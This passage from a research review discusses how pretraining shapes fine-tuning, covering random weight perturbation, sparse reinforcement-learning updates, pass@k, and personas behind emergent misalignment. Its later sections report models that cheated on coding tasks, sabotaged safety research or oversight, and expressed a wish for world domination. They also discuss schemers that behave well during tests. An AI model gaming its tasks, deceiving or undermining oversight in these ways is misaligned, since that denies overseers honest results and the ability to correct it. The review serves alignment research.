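Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how easy it is to improve a pretrained model by luck. They added a small random number to every weight, without using gradients, and tested the result. Write θ for the pretrained weights, ε for the random changes and s for the score on a task. The solution density is the probability that a random change improves the score by at least m:

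δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m].

Among models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the density rose steadily with size. Most of the changed models got better at some tasks and worse at others.

Gan and Isola turned this into a training method. It tries several thousand random changes to the pretrained model, keeps the 50 changed models that do best on the training examples, and has them vote on each answer. With the same amount of training computation, it matched or beat standard methods in most comparisons, on models of up to 8 billion weights. Voting accounts for part of this success, because the single best model did much worse than the 50 together, and the standard methods also improved with voting over many answers.

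Random guessing scored near zero on networks that hadn't been pretrained, whatever their size. So pretraining has to build something before random guessing can find it.

A rough calculation suggests that most of the ability comes from the pretrained weights. The random changes contain no information about the task, so the method learns only which 50 of, say, 5,000 changes to keep. There are about 2^400 ways to choose them, so the choice can hold at most about 400 bits, or 50 bytes. That is far less than a supermask can hold, and too little to encode much of a method for solving word problems.

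Some of the improvement is shallow, though. On a set of school mathematics problems, the method raised the accuracy of a model with 3 billion weights to 86.7%. The gain included 19.0% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format, and another 12.3% that it had answered incorrectly.

Gan and Isola consider their result compatible with the lottery ticket hypothesis, but they describe good solutions as abundant after pretraining instead of rare. Each of their specialists is a nearby model, not a subnetwork, and exists only after someone changes the weights. The specialists therefore resemble the networks that Chiang and colleagues found by guessing more than they resemble Frankle and Carbin's tickets.

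### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct comparison with lottery tickets. In reinforcement learning, the model usually produces its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Mukherjee and colleagues compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, across seven algorithms, and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were effectively unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce answers that developers supply, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

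They then recorded which weights had changed in a full run, reset the model to its starting weights and trained only the weights that had changed. On a set of mathematics problems, the resulting model scored 72.2%, against 69.8% for the full run. About 90.5% of its weights matched the full run's to within 0.00001. They argue that this goes beyond the lottery ticket hypothesis, because training the subnetwork recovers the full run's performance and also nearly the same weights.

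The match is less impressive than it sounds, because weights that training wouldn't have changed match automatically when frozen. In the published model trained with this algorithm, 77% of the weights hadn't changed. If the same share applies here, only about 59% of the weights that did change ended up within that tolerance. The frozen weights also stay in the network and perform most of its computation, whereas Frankle and Carbin deleted the weights outside their subnetwork, so the experiment doesn't isolate a small circuit that can do the task alone.

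The changes may be less sparse than they look. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step. The usual 16-bit number format hides most of the resulting changes because it rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. At a typical learning rate, a weight of 0.02 might move by 0.000003 per step, so it would take about 26 steps in the same direction to change the 16-bit value. They cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that the sparsity disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout.

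Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, likewise call the sparsity a surface artifact. Using a measure that allows for rounding, they found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, and most of the sparsity vanished when they raised the learning rate. But they don't think rounding explains everything, since the visible changes tend to fall in the same places across runs. In one layer of a model, five training runs with different data and algorithms changed sets of weights that overlapped by about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with roughly 0.43 by chance.

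Movva and colleagues found almost no extra overlap between masks when copies of a network shared only their random starting weights. Pretrained weights therefore seem to determine more about later training than random ones do. However, Zhu and colleagues removed the effect by rotating the weights without changing the network's function. The location of the changed weights is therefore a poor guide to which functions training selected.

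### New abilities or better odds

Another way to test for selection is to ask whether the original model could already produce the answers that the trained one gives. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then for that problem

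pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 90% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. On a single attempt, average success rises from 5% to 45%. With 128 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained one still solves only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the success rate for a single attempt at the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the success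 rate within 256 attempts.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems it could solve, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. They also found that the original model assigned a high probability to the trained model's reasoning, though they checked this on only two problems. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more likely. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's answers raised its success rate at every number of attempts.

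Yue and colleagues argue that the training they study selects among answers the model can already give, and their argument doesn't rely on the lottery ticket hypothesis. The comparison to lottery tickets is only an analogy, because a model can assign some probability to a correct solution without containing a separate circuit for it.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the opposite, that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of the original when training follows a curriculum. This could work even if training only strengthens steps the model can already take. Suppose a problem takes four steps and the model gets each one right 1% of the time, so it solves the whole problem once in 100 million attempts. If training on easier problems first raises its success on each step to 90%, it will solve the whole problem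 about 66% of the time, even though practical sampling from the original model would never have found a solution.

Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for longer could surpass the original. They tested models of up to 32 billion weights in early 2025, and developers have since greatly expanded post-training, so the results may be weak evidence about today's most heavily trained systems.

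### When fine-tuning is nearly linear

If fine-tuning changes a model only slightly, the linear approximation may describe it well. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) asked why a model with more than 100 million weights can learn from a couple of dozen examples without overfitting. Across 14 language tasks, they found that fine-tuning often behaved approximately linearly when they phrased the task as predicting a missing word. For instance, a model can classify a film review by reading the review followed by "It was" and predicting "great" or "terrible". Pretraining has already taught the model to do something similar, so it needs little change.

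Wentworth's tangent space account fits such cases quite well, because the candidates are fixed when fine-tuning starts and pretraining has already built the features they use. The result concerns prompts and small datasets, so it doesn't show that long reinforcement learning runs are linear.

Linear training ends at the solution nearest to its starting point, so the result of fine-tuning depends on which solutions are near the pretrained model. This may help explain why training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can have much broader effects.

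### Personas learned in pretraining

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning models on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, using 6,000 examples per subject. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

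To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal signals into separate features. Theirs had about 2.1 million features, which it learned from signals produced by some of GPT-4o's pretraining text. They then proceeded as follows:

1. Measure each feature's average activity before and after fine-tuning, and choose the 1,000 candidates that increased most.
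2. Add each candidate to the original model's signals and see whether the model becomes misaligned.
3. Subtract the most effective ones from the misaligned models and see whether their behaviour improves.

The strongest feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the toxic persona feature. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several other strong features concerned sarcasm. The researchers suggest that pretraining may teach a model many personas, or characters with consistent traits, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the personas likely to give such answers, which also brings out their other traits.

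Reinforcement learning had the same effect, even though it gives the model only a score for each answer. Wang and colleagues take this as a hint that training draws on something already in the model. But they ran the autoencoder on a version of GPT-4o that had already been post-trained, so the experiment doesn't fully establish that the feature came from pretraining.

The later paper *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona directions before anyone trains a misaligned model, whereas the axes of Michaud's circle came from the finished model. It then compares the effects of these directions with those of random ones. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues studied four openly available models and found that misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation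 and sarcasm. Adding individual features to aligned models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text associated with these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

*The persona selection model*, from the AI company Anthropic, proposes a general version of this idea. It describes an assistant such as Anthropic's model Claude as a character that the underlying network simulates, and argues that post-training refines that character "roughly within the space of existing personas". After Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. When Anthropic explicitly told Claude to cheat, the model no longer expressed that desire, presumably because cheating on request is weak evidence of a character's values.

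We can write this kind of selection with Bayes' rule:

P(persona | examples) ∝ P(persona) × P(examples | persona).

Suppose a malicious persona starts out 1,024 times less likely than a well-meaning one, but is twice as likely to produce each bad example. Ten independent examples then make the two personas equally likely.

In the comments on *the persona selection model*, one critic objected that supporters could just as easily have explained the opposite result, a model that wrote insecure code but stayed friendly, because most insecure code comes from careless programmers rather than malicious ones. A defender answered that the training examples looked deliberately harmful, which the critic disputed. The defender's better example was a model that learned to use outdated bird names and then answered as if it were the nineteenth century, even claiming that the United States had 38 states.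 The critic agreed that this was harder to explain away, but still wanted predictions made in advance.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep personas apart. It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while preserving how it answers questionnaires in each persona. If the assistant still became more harmful, selection could occur without that damage.

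None of this work depends on the lottery ticket hypothesis. Personas resemble tickets in that they are available before fine-tuning, but they come from the text used in pretraining rather than from lucky random weights. A persona may also draw on most of the network, since the same knowledge of language and the world helps the model simulate many characters.

### Representing deception and having a deceptive goal

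A basin argument about fine-tuning uses the pretrained model as its base case. That model has learned from text that includes many lies, frauds and stories about treacherous machines, and predicting such text well requires some representation of deception. So developers can't assume that the starting network contains nothing deceptive, though that assumption is more plausible for a network with random weights.

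A model can represent deception without being deceptive. The features that Vetter and colleagues report are evidence that models represent deception. A model can also behave deceptively, by producing lies when a prompt or its training favours them. Wang and colleagues found that models which had learned to cheat on real programming tasks showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight, although they scored zero on the main test of misalignment.

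None of these experiments shows a model behaving well during training to protect a goal, which is how "Risks from Learned Optimization" describes deception. Models with emergent misalignment instead misbehave openly, and some mention a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

Open misbehaviour is also easy to train away. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code. This suggests that the later training suppressed the broader persona without fully undoing what the model had learned from the insecure code.

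Fine-tuning might not suppress a persona that gives good answers for bad reasons, since its answers would fit the training examples. Demski's argument is stronger for a pretrained model than for random weights, because a pretrained model can already simulate a schemer. But simulating a schemer in a story is very different from pursuing its goal across thousands of unrelated training examples, and the model would have to adopt that persona without being asked.

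Selection among personas may also become less important as post-training grows. Anthropic leaves open whether post-training gives a model goals beyond those of the character it simulates. One commenter on its proposal cited *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. In it, training on long tasks gradually distorts an honest assistant's values until little of its original identity remains. In that case, training would create the deceptive goal, so checking the pretrained model's personas wouldn't rule it out.

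Still, a pretrained model's starting tendencies give developers more to study and change than random weights do. Anthropic suggests adding better examples of AI characters to the training data. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, a level at which their tests detected no misalignment. But they identified that feature by studying models that misbehaved openly, and doing the same with a schemer that behaved well in every test would be much harder.
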